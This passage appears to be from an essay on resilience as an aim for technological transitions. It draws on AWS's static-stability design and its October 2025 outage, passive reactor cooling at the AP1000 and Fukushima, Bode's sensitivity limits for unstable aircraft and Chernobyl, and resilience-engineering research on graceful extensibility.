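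AWS achieves this by separating the control plane, which makes changes such as adding a server, from the data plane, which does the daily work of whatever already exists. When a customer rents a new virtual server, the control plane has to find a physical machine with room for it, connect it to the network, prepare its storage, issue credentials, install security rules, record all this and send the settings wherever they are needed. Once the server is running, the data plane only has to move its network traffic and read and write its data.

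Each physical machine keeps its own copy of the routing information it needs. If the control plane fails, the machine won't receive updates about new servers or changed security rules, but traffic that was flowing before the failure continues.

The control plane is more likely to fail than the data plane because, like Manheim's modern farm, it has more parts and more dependencies. A crisis makes this worse, because some of the control plane may be in the damaged zone, and a plan to replace lost servers needs every step of a launch to work when those steps are least reliable. AWS's *Static stability* therefore recommends recovery methods that need the fewest changes. An older AWS guide, *Control planes and data planes*, advises engineers to first stop sending work to the damaged zone, which the data plane can do alone, and only then attempt changes through the control plane.

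These designs do react to failures, but they use equipment that is already running, so nobody has to build or find anything during the emergency. For example, a load balancer, which shares requests among servers, detects that some servers have stopped answering and sends their requests elsewhere, and a standby database takes over from a failed one.

### The arithmetic of spare capacity

Suppose a service in three zones handles 300 requests a second, 100 in each zone. If one zone fails, the other two must handle 150 each. AWS therefore gives every zone enough capacity for 150. Total capacity is 450 requests a second, 50 per cent more than the service normally needs, and each zone usually runs at about 66 per cent of the load AWS has tested it for.

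A system with n zones needs extra capacity of 1/(n − 1) to survive the loss of one. That is 100 per cent with two zones, 50 per cent with three and 20 per cent with six. Surviving the loss of two zones out of three would require 200 per cent, since the remaining zone would have to carry the whole load.

Spare capacity doesn't help if the load balancer can't detect that a zone is bad. This can happen when a software bug spoils some requests but the servers still pass their health checks. In a region with three zones, a third of the requests then continue to go to the bad one. If each service spreads its requests over the whole region, every call is another chance to land in the bad zone, so a request that passes through N services avoids it with probability (2/3)^N. If the services are zonal, so that a request stays in the zone where it started, the probability remains 2/3 however many services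 it uses.

| Services a request passes through | Chance of avoiding the bad zone, regional services | Chance, zonal services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 67% |
| 5 | 13% | 67% |
| 10 | 2% | 67% |

Zonal services still fail a third of the requests, but the other two zones are unaffected, so a customer can move everything there. This design adds complexity because AWS and its customers have to manage a separate copy of the service in each zone. AWS uses it mainly for the basic services that others depend on.

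### The outage of October 2025

On 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region severely tested these ideas. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that maintained the network address of DynamoDB, a database many other AWS services rely on.

One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans listing the machines the address should point to. AWS ran three copies of another program, the Enactor, in separate zones to apply these plans, so that the others could still do so if one failed. That night one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, began to apply it and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor, whose check was by now out of date, then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted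 that old plan, so the address no longer pointed to any machines. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, and engineers had to repair the system by hand.

By AWS's own account, the virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout the outage, but customers couldn't start new ones, as expected from AWS's design. This static stability did not extend to the layers above the servers. Programs that needed DynamoDB couldn't reach it even when their servers were running well, and heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

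Engineers restored the address after about two and a half hours, but launches of new servers took 14 hours to return to normal. The system that manages physical machines had to renew its claim on each of them every few minutes, and many claims expired during the fault. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many claims that the renewals timed out, which created more work. AWS had no procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines to clear the queues.

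Other automatic reactions did further damage. New servers joined the load-balancing system before their network settings had arrived, so they failed health checks although nothing was wrong with them. The results alternated between healthy and unhealthy, which overloaded the checking system, and automatic failover then removed working capacity. The connection errors stopped after engineers switched the failover off. In Redshift, a service for analysing large data sets, credentials expired and the automation tried to replace the affected machines but could not launch new ones. Some Redshift customers waited until the early morning of 21 October for service to return.

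AWS's support site moved to another region as planned. Its designers had also designed it to bypass the account system if that system failed to respond. But the account system returned invalid responses instead of none, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate users.

AWS needs automation despite its risks, because DynamoDB alone requires hundreds of thousands of address records, far too many for people to maintain by hand. AWS planned to turn the address software back on after fixing it, and to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The second change is closer to static stability because it limits the harm a mistaken reaction can do.

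### Cooling a reactor without power

A nuclear reactor continues to produce heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel is still decaying. If nothing removes this heat, it damages the fuel. Older plants generally rely on pumps and electrically controlled valves to remove it. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor uses gravity, convection and condensation.

Westinghouse's *AP1000 Plant Passive Safety Systems and Timeline for Station Blackout* describes what should happen if the plant loses power from both the grid and its standby generators. Control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within about a minute. Hot water from the core then rises to a heat exchanger in a large tank, cools, becomes denser and sinks back to the core. After about five hours the water in the tank boils. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel vessel around the reactor and runs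 back into the tank. At around six hours valves open, and water drains from a tank on the roof over the outside of the vessel, carrying heat away as it evaporates. Operators don't have to do anything for the first 72 hours. After that, they start small generators and pump more water to the roof.

The 72-hour period follows an industry standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* describes the standard as passive systems working for 72 hours without operators or outside support, after which active systems may have to refill them.

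Westinghouse's design document for Europe originally stated that the reactor could cool itself in this way indefinitely. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation found no justification for the amount of condensed water that Westinghouse assumed would return to the tank, according to its *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017). If too much water dripped elsewhere, the heat exchanger would eventually stand above the water and stop working. Westinghouse had expected the water to run through small openings in a girder and a stiffening ring on the vessel wall, but in tests too little of it did. Westinghouse blocked the openings, added pipes to carry the water to the tank, and limited how long it claimed the reactor could cool itself.

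When the NRC was certifying the design, a member of the public objected that it relied too much on passive systems, but the NRC (2006) disagreed. The later tests show why such a system needs thorough testing, though they don't show that the objection was right overall. A pump that delivers too little water can have a backup, but workers could hardly install new gutters inside a sealed vessel during an accident.

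### Fukushima

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, also had a passive cooling system, an isolation condenser that worked by natural circulation once motor-driven valves had opened. A system of this type needs more water within about eight hours, according to the American Nuclear Society. The condenser failed almost immediately in the accident of March 2011.

According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, as planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the generators and electrical panels, and in Units 1 and 2 the batteries failed too.

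The designers of Unit 1 gave the isolation condenser fail-safe logic. A loss of power in the control circuit would trigger the same signal as a burst pipe, for all four valves to close. The control circuit apparently lost power slightly before the motors did, so the motors could still move the two inner valves most of the way shut. Those valves were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them. With no working instruments, the operators at first assumed that the condenser was running. They took about three hours to be sure that it wasn't, and staff at the site's emergency centre weren't sure until nearly midnight.

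Unit 2 depended on a pump driven by the reactor's own steam. The operators had started it just before they lost power. The power to move the valves seems to have failed before the control logic could signal them to close, so they stayed open. The pump ran for almost three days with nobody able to control it. Unit 3 had similar pumps and a battery that survived the flood, so its operators could see what was happening and ration the electricity.

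| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery power after the tsunami | none | none | about 35 hours |
| State of the cooling system | valves mostly shut | valves stuck open | under operators' control |
| How long it ran after the tsunami | hardly at all | about 70 hours | about 36 hours |
| Estimated start of core damage, after the earthquake | 4 to 7 hours | 75 to 85 hours | 36 to 40 hours |

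Unit 2 kept its cooling longest, even though nobody could control it. This was luck rather than design, and three reactors with different equipment don't make a fair comparison. Unit 2's core was eventually damaged too. A passive system can give people time, but they still need the means to use it. During those three days workers prepared hoses and valves but never managed to vent the containment, and for much of the time the fire engines were in use at the other reactors. The plant's emergency procedures had not covered a complete loss of power, and staff were taking batteries out of their own cars to run instruments and valves.

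The AP1000 avoids the mistake in Unit 1's design. In draft replies to the NRC, Westinghouse wrote that the parts of its cooling system "fail to their safe position" when all power is lost (*Draft Responses and AP1000 DCD Mark-ups for Levy Condensate Return RAI Questions*, forwarded for the energy company Duke by Waters, 2014). An interview in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) described a total blackout as an event the reactor is designed for. The NRC's task force on Fukushima found that the AP1000 already had many of the features the task force recommended (quoted in Oriani, 2019). Still, the 72-hour figure is based on tests and calculations rather than on a real accident.

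Which position is safe also depends on the failure. For Unit 1's condenser, closed valves were safe if a pipe had burst but disastrous if the power had failed, so the designers had to decide which failure to protect against. Redshift's expiring credentials involved a similar choice, since they keep out an intruder with a stolen password but can also stop a legitimate system that can't renew them.

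### The price and the limit

Static stability costs money every day, even when nothing fails. A manager who looks only at the days without failures will see servers running at two-thirds of capacity and want to remove some.

As an invented example, suppose each of three zones has an independent 1 per cent chance of being down at the busiest hour of the year. Without spare capacity, the loss of any zone overloads the others, and the chance of that is about 3 per cent. With 50 per cent extra capacity, the service fails only if at least two zones are down together, and the chance falls to about 0.03 per cent. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance of an event that disables the whole region, the total risk is about 0.13 per cent, with about three-quarters of it coming from the regional event. Increasing the extra capacity to 200 per cent, enough for one zone to carry everything, would still leave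 a risk of about 0.1 per cent.

Such an event occurred in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit AWS data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. Distance between zones helps protect against storms and earthquakes, but an attacker can choose to hit several zones. Six months after the strikes, AWS told customers that it could not restore data they had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones.

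Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that most customers resumed operations elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. They had to respond, and they could because some of their data was outside the area the designers had treated as one unit.

In this sense static stability is a form of robustness. It protects against failures somebody imagined, such as the loss of one zone or all electrical power. It can also cover some causes nobody thought of, since the AP1000's water will drain from the roof whether a flood or a fire has cut the power. The designer has to foresee the kind of loss, which is easier than foreseeing every cause.

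### Protecting a function in a changing society

A design that keeps working without a response protects an essential function and gives up much of the present state. In a blackout, an AP1000 reactor stops generating electricity, which is its purpose, and only keeps its fuel cool. An AWS service that loses a zone has a third fewer servers but still answers requests. Preserving the present state would mean keeping the reactor at full power or restoring every server.

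In the town whose typists lost their jobs to word processors, paying them an income while they looked for other work would protect a function even if the typing pool closed.

Static stability can be applied to a society by analogy, though no engineer quoted here proposes this. A society's control plane would be the bodies that make changes, such as parliaments, regulators and company boards. Its data plane would be the daily work of growing food, treating patients and paying wages. The society would be statically stable, for a time, if that work continued while the decision-makers were overwhelmed or deadlocked. Stockpiles of food and medicine would help. So would manual fallbacks, such as paper records in a hospital that normally relies on software, and legal defaults, such as a rule that last year's budget continues until parliament agrees on a new one.

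The engineering cases suggest judging such measures by how much has to happen before they work. Grain in a national warehouse feeds nobody until an official releases it and lorries deliver it, whereas food in people's kitchens needs neither. Paper records work as a fallback only if the forms are on the ward and the nurses have practised with them. Unlike spare servers, people lose skills they don't use. A hospital that lets software read all its scans may still employ radiologists ten years later, but they may no longer read scans well.

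Defaults also raise the same problem as Unit 1's valves. If a benefits office loses its records, it can keep paying everyone, including people who no longer qualify, or stop paying until it has checked each case. Neither choice is safe for everybody, so someone has to decide in advance which mistake would do more harm.

The analogy is weakest in how the problem changes over time. Passive cooling works partly because the fuel produces less and less heat after shutdown. An AP1000's fuel gives off about 1 per cent of the reactor's full power two hours later, and just over a third of 1 per cent after three days. A technological transition may instead affect more occupations each year. Six months of income would support a typist between jobs, but it would not be enough if the next job disappeared too.

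## The limits of keeping an unstable system steady by constant correction

Static stability suits systems that keep working, or grow less dangerous, when nobody responds. Other systems, which engineers call unstable, get worse when left alone. A broomstick balanced on a palm falls unless the hand keeps moving, and the further it leans, the faster it falls. The stick has an equilibrium, since it would stay up if it were perfectly upright, but without the hand's corrections that equilibrium has no basin of attraction, meaning no range of leans from which the stick would return to upright.

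In *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Gunter Stein (1989) warned his colleagues that society was letting them run more and more dangerous systems, most of them unstable. He noted that unstable systems are harder to control than stable ones, by an amount engineers can calculate, and that they fail if their controller fails. Even with a good controller, they are stable only near their operating point, so a large enough disturbance still overwhelms them. These facts matter for the choice of aim because a society that relies on adapting to a danger that grows by itself is relying on constant correction.

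### What feedback can and cannot remove

Feedback means measuring how far a system is from where it should be and acting to reduce the gap. It works well against slow disturbances but badly against fast ones, because each correction takes time. By the time someone balancing a stick on their hand responds to a quick wobble, the stick may already be swinging back, and the correction adds to the swing.

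Engineers use a quantity called sensitivity, S, to compare the effect of a disturbance with and without correction. Correction halves the effect if S is 0.5 and doubles it if S is 2. S varies with the frequency of the disturbance, measured in radians per second (rad/s), where about 6.3 rad/s is one full cycle per second. The available bandwidth is the highest frequency at which the whole system still responds as its designer expects. Slow sensors, computers and motors limit this bandwidth, as do parts that bend.

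Hendrik Bode, an early theorist of feedback, found that correction cannot make S small everywhere. For a stable system,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

and for an unstable one,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π(p₁ + p₂ + …)

Here ω is frequency, and each p is the rate at which one unstable part of the system diverges, with a small deviation growing as e^(pt). The equations hold for every controller that stabilises the system, provided everything behaves linearly and nothing responds infinitely fast.

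The conserved quantity is the logarithm of sensitivity, summed over all frequencies. In the printed version of the lecture, Stein (2003) called it "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. On this logarithmic scale, reductions in sensitivity at some frequencies are matched by equal increases at others if the system is stable, and by larger increases if it is unstable.

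Suppose a designer can shape the response up to 40 rad/s and wants to halve every disturbance below 10 rad/s. Correction will then amplify disturbances between 10 and 40 rad/s. Assuming the designer spreads this amplification evenly, it will be 26 per cent if the system is stable without correction. If the uncorrected system diverges at a rate of 6 per second, those disturbances will be multiplied by about 2.4. With unlimited bandwidth, the designer could spread the amplification so widely that it would be negligible at any one frequency, but that would require precise responses at frequencies where real equipment no longer behaves predictably.

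### Why a short stick is harder to balance

A stick with nearly all its mass at the top diverges from upright at the rate p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length, so a shorter stick falls faster. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, showed that small errors in what a person sees turn into larger movements of the stick. In the worst case, the errors are amplified by at least e^(pτ), where τ is the human delay of about 0.3 seconds, most of which comes from vision. The table applies this bound to a light stick with its mass at the top. For a uniform stick, L is two-thirds of the actual length.

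| Effective length L | Divergence rate p, per second | Time for a small lean to double | Least possible worst-case amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.8 | 0.38 s | 1.7 |
| 1 m | 3.1 | 0.22 s | 2.6 |
| 25 cm | 6.3 | 0.11 s | 6.5 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 0.07 s | about 20 |

No strategy gets below these figures while the delay stays at 0.3 seconds. Practice helps partly because it shortens the delay.

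Where the person looks also matters. By the same theory, someone who watches the middle of a one-metre stick, with the top hidden by the brim of a cap, faces an amplification of at least 15, which is worse than when watching the top of the 25-centimetre stick. The middle can look almost still while the stick is swinging, so the person gets poor information even though the stick falls fairly slowly.

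### The X-29 and the X-59

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose pitched up, lift increased and pushed it up further. Designers accept this kind of instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which adds weight and counteracts some of the wings' lift. At some speeds, without correction, the X-29's deviations grew at a rate of 6 per second, about as fast as those of a one-foot stick balanced on end.

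To see how well any controller could do, Stein assumed a simple shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency up to W₁, the limit of the range where the aircraft needs good performance. It then stays at a peak M up to the available bandwidth Wₐ, and equals 1 beyond that. Putting this shape into the Bode integral gives

W₁(ln M − 1) + (Wₐ − W₁) ln M = πp

and therefore

M = exp[(πp + W₁)/Wₐ]

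With p = 6, W₁ = 3 and Wₐ = 40 rad/s, the peak is about 1.73.

Aircraft engineers usually state safety requirements as a phase margin, the extra lag the controls can tolerate before corrections start to reinforce the error. It is measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. A peak of M guarantees a margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/2M), which here is about 34 degrees. The military standard required 45. To guarantee that, the X-29 would have needed about twice the available bandwidth, or an airframe that diverged less than half as fast. The real margin can exceed the guarantee, but a workable version of Stein's idealised controller reached only 35 degrees.

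Several design teams had used automated methods that hid this limit, and they argued over what the others were doing wrong before accepting that the hardware was the problem. The X-29 flew under a relaxed requirement and completed 374 test flights without an accident, so constant correction can work even with a thin margin. Stein's rule of thumb for later aircraft was that available bandwidth should be at least ten times the divergence rate, whereas the X-29's was less than seven times.

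*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a 2025 paper by NASA's Jared Grauer, checked Stein's calculation against detailed models of the aircraft. The general insight held, and 40 rad/s was a suitable figure. The limit came mainly from lag above about 20 rad/s in the hydraulic actuators that moved the control surfaces, combined with the design of the control law. Stein had attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computers, but the airframe began to bend at about 70 rad/s, and the computers were fast enough.

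In one of Grauer's models, adding lead compensation to the control law raised the available bandwidth from about 16 to 40 rad/s, whereas Stein had treated that bandwidth as a property of the hardware that no controller could change. Lead compensation responds to how quickly the motion is changing and so partly anticipates it. The Bode integral still applied to the aircraft, but the better controller could satisfy it over a wider range of frequencies.

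Grauer then studied the X-59, an experimental supersonic aircraft with a quieter sonic boom. At worst it diverges at about 3.1 per second, half as fast as the X-29. Yet it was not much easier to control, because its structure starts to bend at about 33 rad/s, also roughly half the X-29's figure, which reduces the usable range of response.

Stein's formula can show that a design will be difficult, but it proved too crude for designing the X-59 and cannot establish whether a particular aircraft is safe. An estimate based on the X-59's hardware made the aircraft look more robust than the detailed models did. The margins Grauer calculated directly were acceptable, but by then engineers had replaced the general military requirements with lower ones suited to the aircraft's mission.

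### When the corrector fails

Servers already running on AWS keep running if its control plane fails, but if all the flight computers on an X-29 fail, in Stein's words, "you eject or you die". He estimated that even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so designers install several copies and use the output that most of them agree on. With three copies, the majority is still right after one has failed. If each copy fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about three in 100 million.

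However, copies of a channel share its design errors, a weakness Manheim found in spare parts generally. The X-29 therefore backed up its three digital channels with three simpler analogue ones.

The Airbus A320 also relies on computers to carry out the pilot's commands, but its airframe is stable. Stein noted that if its electronic controls failed, the crew could keep cruising and land it with a mechanical trim system, although a failure just before touchdown might be catastrophic. An active controller is much less worrying when the system it controls can stay steady without it for a while.

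### When the corrector reaches its limit

Every corrector has a maximum strength. The simplest unstable system with a limited corrector is

dx/dt = px + u, with u between −U and U

where x is the deviation and u is the correction. If x is greater than U/p, the system diverges even under full correction. The basin of attraction therefore runs from −U/p to U/p, and doubling the divergence rate halves its width.

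A delay of τ narrows the basin further, because a deviation grows by a factor of e^(pτ) before the correction begins. The largest deviation that the corrector can reverse is then (U/p)e^(−pτ). This limit halves with each doubling time of delay, so a delay of three doubling times reduces it to an eighth of U/p.

Correctors also have a maximum speed. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, small commands produced a response that overshot but settled. With slightly larger commands, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft diverged. This is an example of saturation, the point at which current demands have used up a system's ability to respond.

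Saturation destroyed two Gripen fighters, made by the Swedish company Saab. The Gripen diverged about half as fast as the X-29. The first crashed while landing on an early test flight in February 1989, and the pilot survived with minor injuries. Engineers rewrote the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993. According to FlightGlobal, extreme stick movements could saturate the computers, and the control surfaces could not move fast enough to keep up, so the aircraft responded late and began to oscillate. Saab's next software kept the aircraft within the range where correction worked by limiting the pilot's commands when the surfaces approached their top speed.

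The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes dangerous oscillations between pilots and aircraft as "cliff-like", because an aircraft may fly superbly until they suddenly begin. Most of the severe oscillations on record involved control surfaces moving as fast as they could. A long run of good performance under normal operating conditions is therefore weak evidence that a system is far from instability.

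### Chernobyl

Stein's last case was the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. In a reactor of this type, more steam in the core could strengthen the nuclear reaction, which produced more heat and more steam. At normal power other effects outweighed this, but at low power the reactor could become unstable. During a test at about 6 per cent of full power, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn, the steam began to increase. The rods went in at full speed, but the power still rose out of control. Stein estimated from the final rise that the power diverged at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, no faster than a ten-foot broomstick falling from upright.

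By that standard the reactor was much less unstable than the X-29, but its control system was far slower. The emergency rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, long enough for about 40 to 50 doublings at Stein's rate. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the rods could also briefly strengthen the reaction at the bottom of the core, because the graphite section on the end of a fully withdrawn rod displaced water there as the rod moved down.

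The operators also had poor information. The computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate how much control the rods still provided. At low power, with some systems switched off, the only working detectors were outside the core and could not show how power was distributed inside it.

The IAEA report also corrects the early Soviet account, which had shaped Stein's version. Stein said that a rule forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat and that the automatic shutdowns the operators disabled would have saved the plant. No such rule existed, and the advisers no longer believed that the blocked shutdown signal they had once singled out would have prevented the accident. They blamed the reactor's design more than they had before, but could not say for certain what started the final surge.

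The corrections strengthen Stein's general point. Engineers had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none. So correction also failed when people had three years to act rather than a few seconds.

### What carries over to societies

None of these results holds as a theorem for societies. The Bode integral requires a system whose rules stay fixed and whose responses are proportional to the pushes it receives. In a society, people change the rules and act on what they expect to happen. A society also has no single agreed operating point, and many groups make corrections at once.

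*Elements of a Theory of Design Limits to Optimal Policy* (Brock and Durlauf, 2004) proves a version of the integral for simplified economies, in which a policy that reduces slow swings in output or inflation makes some faster ones worse. The size of the trade-off depends on the model. Brock and Durlauf treat the case without the extra penalty for instability as the main one, since many economic models have no unstable part. Their theorem limits what a policymaker can do within a given model, so applying it to a real economy requires showing that the economy resembles the model.

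The closest social parallel is an epidemic, where each infection leads to more. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, asked whether governments could hold infections at a chosen level by tightening and loosening restrictions as test results came in. Under optimistic assumptions, this required the total delay in measuring, deciding and acting to be less than about a quarter of the epidemic's doubling time. Before the lockdowns in China, Italy, France and Britain, cases were doubling every four to six days, so governments would have had to respond within about a day. Test reports alone lagged by 9 to 12 days.

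Casella's calculation applies to a carefully tuned linear controller, and he points out that no theorem extends it to every possible policy. The data also show that some correction came from outside government. In China and France, the spread slowed before lockdown could have had any effect, possibly because people had become frightened and changed their behaviour.

A strict enough lockdown worked despite the delay because it removed the instability. Once each infected person infected fewer than one other on average, the epidemic shrank without governments having to make fine adjustments. They still had to act early. In Casella's model of Italy, active cases peaked at eight times the number at the start of the lockdown.

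The question that does carry over is how quickly a harm grows compared with the time people need to notice it, decide what to do and act. Suppose a regulator takes three years to respond to a new kind of fraud. If the fraud doubles every 12 years, it will be about a fifth larger when the response begins. If it doubles every year, it will be eight times as large, and measures designed for its original size will probably fail. The regulator's adaptive capacity is the same in both cases, but relying on it is safe only in the first.

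Adaptation is therefore a safe aim only where corrections are fast relative to the divergence they must correct. People can respond faster, provided that haste doesn't cause errors, as when AWS's automatic failover removed working servers. They can also correct for predicted divergence, as the X-29's control law did, or watch a better indicator. Or they can slow the change itself, just as a longer stick is easier to balance because it falls more slowly. A slower transition may give adaptive methods time to work, although supporters of adaptation sometimes treat slowing a change as resistance to it.

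## Resilience engineering and the capacity to meet surprise

Resilience engineers study how people and organisations cope with events that nobody planned for, and how to help them cope better. A flight computer, by contrast, corrects deviations that its designers expected. Resilience engineering grew out of accident research. According to Ohio State University, the systems engineer David Woods began developing it between 2000 and 2003 as part of the response to several accidents at NASA.

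### What NASA's losses suggested

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Investigators found that a crowded launch schedule had cut training short and that staff had no adequate way to report problems. Diane Vaughan, who later studied the accident, used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually accept a bad practice because it hasn't yet caused a disaster. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people.

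In *How to Design a Safety Organization*, Woods points out that the inquiry into the Columbia accident and an earlier one into a series of failed Mars missions reached much the same diagnosis. Managers under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper" got little feedback about their shrinking safety margins and unintentionally accepted riskier and riskier decisions.

Like the OECD, resilience engineers accept that conventional risk management works for known dangers, but they think any list of dangers will be incomplete. They also think most systems are more brittle than the people in charge believe, and that staff hide this by spotting bottlenecks early and filling gaps in the plans. A rule that stops staff from improvising may therefore prevent some errors but also remove what keeps the system going.

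### Four abilities

In *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, Erik Hollnagel (2009), another founder of the field, gave a working definition of a resilient system as one that can adjust how it functions before, during or after a disturbance, so that it continues to perform as required. He divides this capacity into the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate.

In a hospital that has begun to use software to read scans, staff can respond if radiologists are ready to take over when the software fails. They monitor by checking a sample of the results for early signs of trouble. They learn if they find out why the software missed a tumour and change their practice. They anticipate if they ask, years ahead, who will be able to read a scan unaided once the older radiologists retire.

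NASA applied the framework to the International Space Station after a spacewalk in July 2013 went wrong. Forty-four minutes into it, an astronaut reported water inside his helmet. He kept working while the water spread to his face, and by the time he was back inside he had trouble seeing and breathing. *Best Practices for Organizational Resilience in the International Space Station (ISS) Program* (Holbrook, Nemeth and colleagues, 2025) reports the study, which was finished in 2017. The researchers interviewed 17 staff, watched four spacewalks and sorted 1,343 extracts from their interview notes by theme.

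Holbrook and colleagues found that the programme planned very thoroughly for known problems, but that this led some staff to presume the plans covered every risk. One interviewee said that everything that could possibly go wrong "has already been thought about". Good anticipation had apparently weakened monitoring. The researchers made 14 recommendations, including practice at making decisions under uncertainty and debriefings about what had surprised people. Their study couldn't show whether following this advice would make the station safer.

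### Which kind of resilience could be an aim

Engineers use "resilience" as loosely as ecologists do. *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts the technical uses into four groups. The last column of the table covers each one as an aim for a technological transition.

| Meaning | What a system with it can do | As an aim for a transition |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | return to equilibrium after a trauma | suits damage to something worth restoring, but the old equilibrium may no longer exist |
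| Robustness | withstand a wider range of disturbances | protects chosen functions against foreseen kinds of loss |
| Graceful extensibility | stretch when a surprise exceeds its limits | keeps essential functions going through a surprise |
| Sustained adaptability | keep its ability to adapt as conditions evolve | suits a long transition, but leaves open where it should lead |

Rebound is close to engineering resilience, and the spare servers that AWS keeps running are a form of robustness. Graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability are better aims for a transition because neither requires anyone to foresee the disturbance or restore the previous state. But a system can have the first without the second. Nurses who work double shifts may get a hospital through one epidemic, but if half of them then resign, the hospital will be less able to cope with the next. A transition that lasts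 for decades needs sustained adaptability.

### The theory of graceful extensibility

Woods built a theory on the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change continues. Finite resources limit the range of events that any unit, whether a person, team or organisation, can handle. As change continues, something will eventually fall outside that range, and the unit will need a way to extend it. No unit can do this alone for every surprise, so each depends on neighbours, which can help or hinder it. Each unit also sees only part of the situation and tends to overestimate what it can handle, so it has to keep checking that estimate.

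Woods called the theory's ten statements "proto-theorems". They are not theorems in the mathematical sense, because even with limited resources and continuing change, demand might never exceed the limit if all the changes are small. The theory must also assume that some changes will be large, which is easy to grant for something like the spread of AI.

The opposite of graceful extensibility is brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) argues that the quantity to watch is capacity for manoeuvre, the unused part of a system's ability to respond. A system is saturated when it has none left, and the risk of saturation depends on how much capacity remains relative to what current and coming events will require.

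A system's current performance may not show how much capacity it has left. Suppose two emergency departments each have 20 treatment places, and one has 12 patients while the other has 18. Both are treating everyone promptly, so their results look equally good. If a road accident sends six more people to either one, the first has room for all of them, but the second is full after two. The second department could extend its capacity by calling in off-duty staff, treating patients in a corridor or postponing less urgent work. Whether it can do so in time depends on arrangements it made before the accident.

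### Three ways adaptive systems fail

In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe three patterns of failure, with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management.

In decompensation, a system uses up its capacity to respond as problems spread faster than people can deal with them. If the commander at a large fire waits to call extra crews until they are clearly needed, the crews will arrive too late, because the fire grows while they travel. Commanders therefore try to keep some crews in reserve, even when those crews could be useful right away. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) calls the AWS outage of October 2025 a benchmark failure. The outage included a similar collapse, when renewals piled up faster than the system could clear them. Woods thinks skill at anticipation offsets this risk. Late feedback can't offset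 it, as the epidemic and aircraft examples showed.

Units work at cross-purposes when each protects itself in a way that harms the whole. Stephens, Woods and colleagues, in *Colliding Dilemmas*, observed this between emergency departments and the wards that take their patients. One intensive care unit delayed or refused patients until the emergency department had finished laboratory tests or intensive treatments. The practice may have begun with a policy that required one nurse for each intensive care patient. It preserved the unit's margin but reduced the emergency department's. Other research has found that critically ill patients do worse when their transfer to intensive care is delayed.

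Emergency departments sometimes retaliated. One moved admitted patients into the corridors of other wards without asking. Elsewhere, staff reserved hospital beds before they needed them. But one hospital shared the burden between its emergency department, which gave up one of its five treatment areas for patients waiting for a ward, and the wards, which supplied the nurses. Stephens and colleagues think defensive moves are generally bad for the hospital as a whole, but leave open whether there are exceptions. Moving patients into ward corridors may be one, since a study of that practice found no worse outcomes.

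In these cases, capacity for manoeuvre can rise in every department that measures it while patients wait longer between departments. In a wider transition, a firm that replaces its junior staff may gain room to manoeuvre, but it may also leave colleges and benefits offices with less. Anyone who aims to protect adaptive capacity must therefore decide whose capacity to protect.

The third pattern is getting stuck in an outdated approach. Insulating foam had struck Columbia and other shuttles on earlier flights, and the shuttles had returned safely. On Columbia's last launch, foam made a hole in the left wing that let in hot gas during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that people throughout NASA had come to tolerate foam strikes without enough engineering justification. They had treated each safe return as evidence that strikes were harmless, when it could also have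 been luck. Woods cites the accident as a case of people discounting evidence under pressure to meet production goals, and recommends revising a model as evidence accumulates instead of waiting for it to fail.

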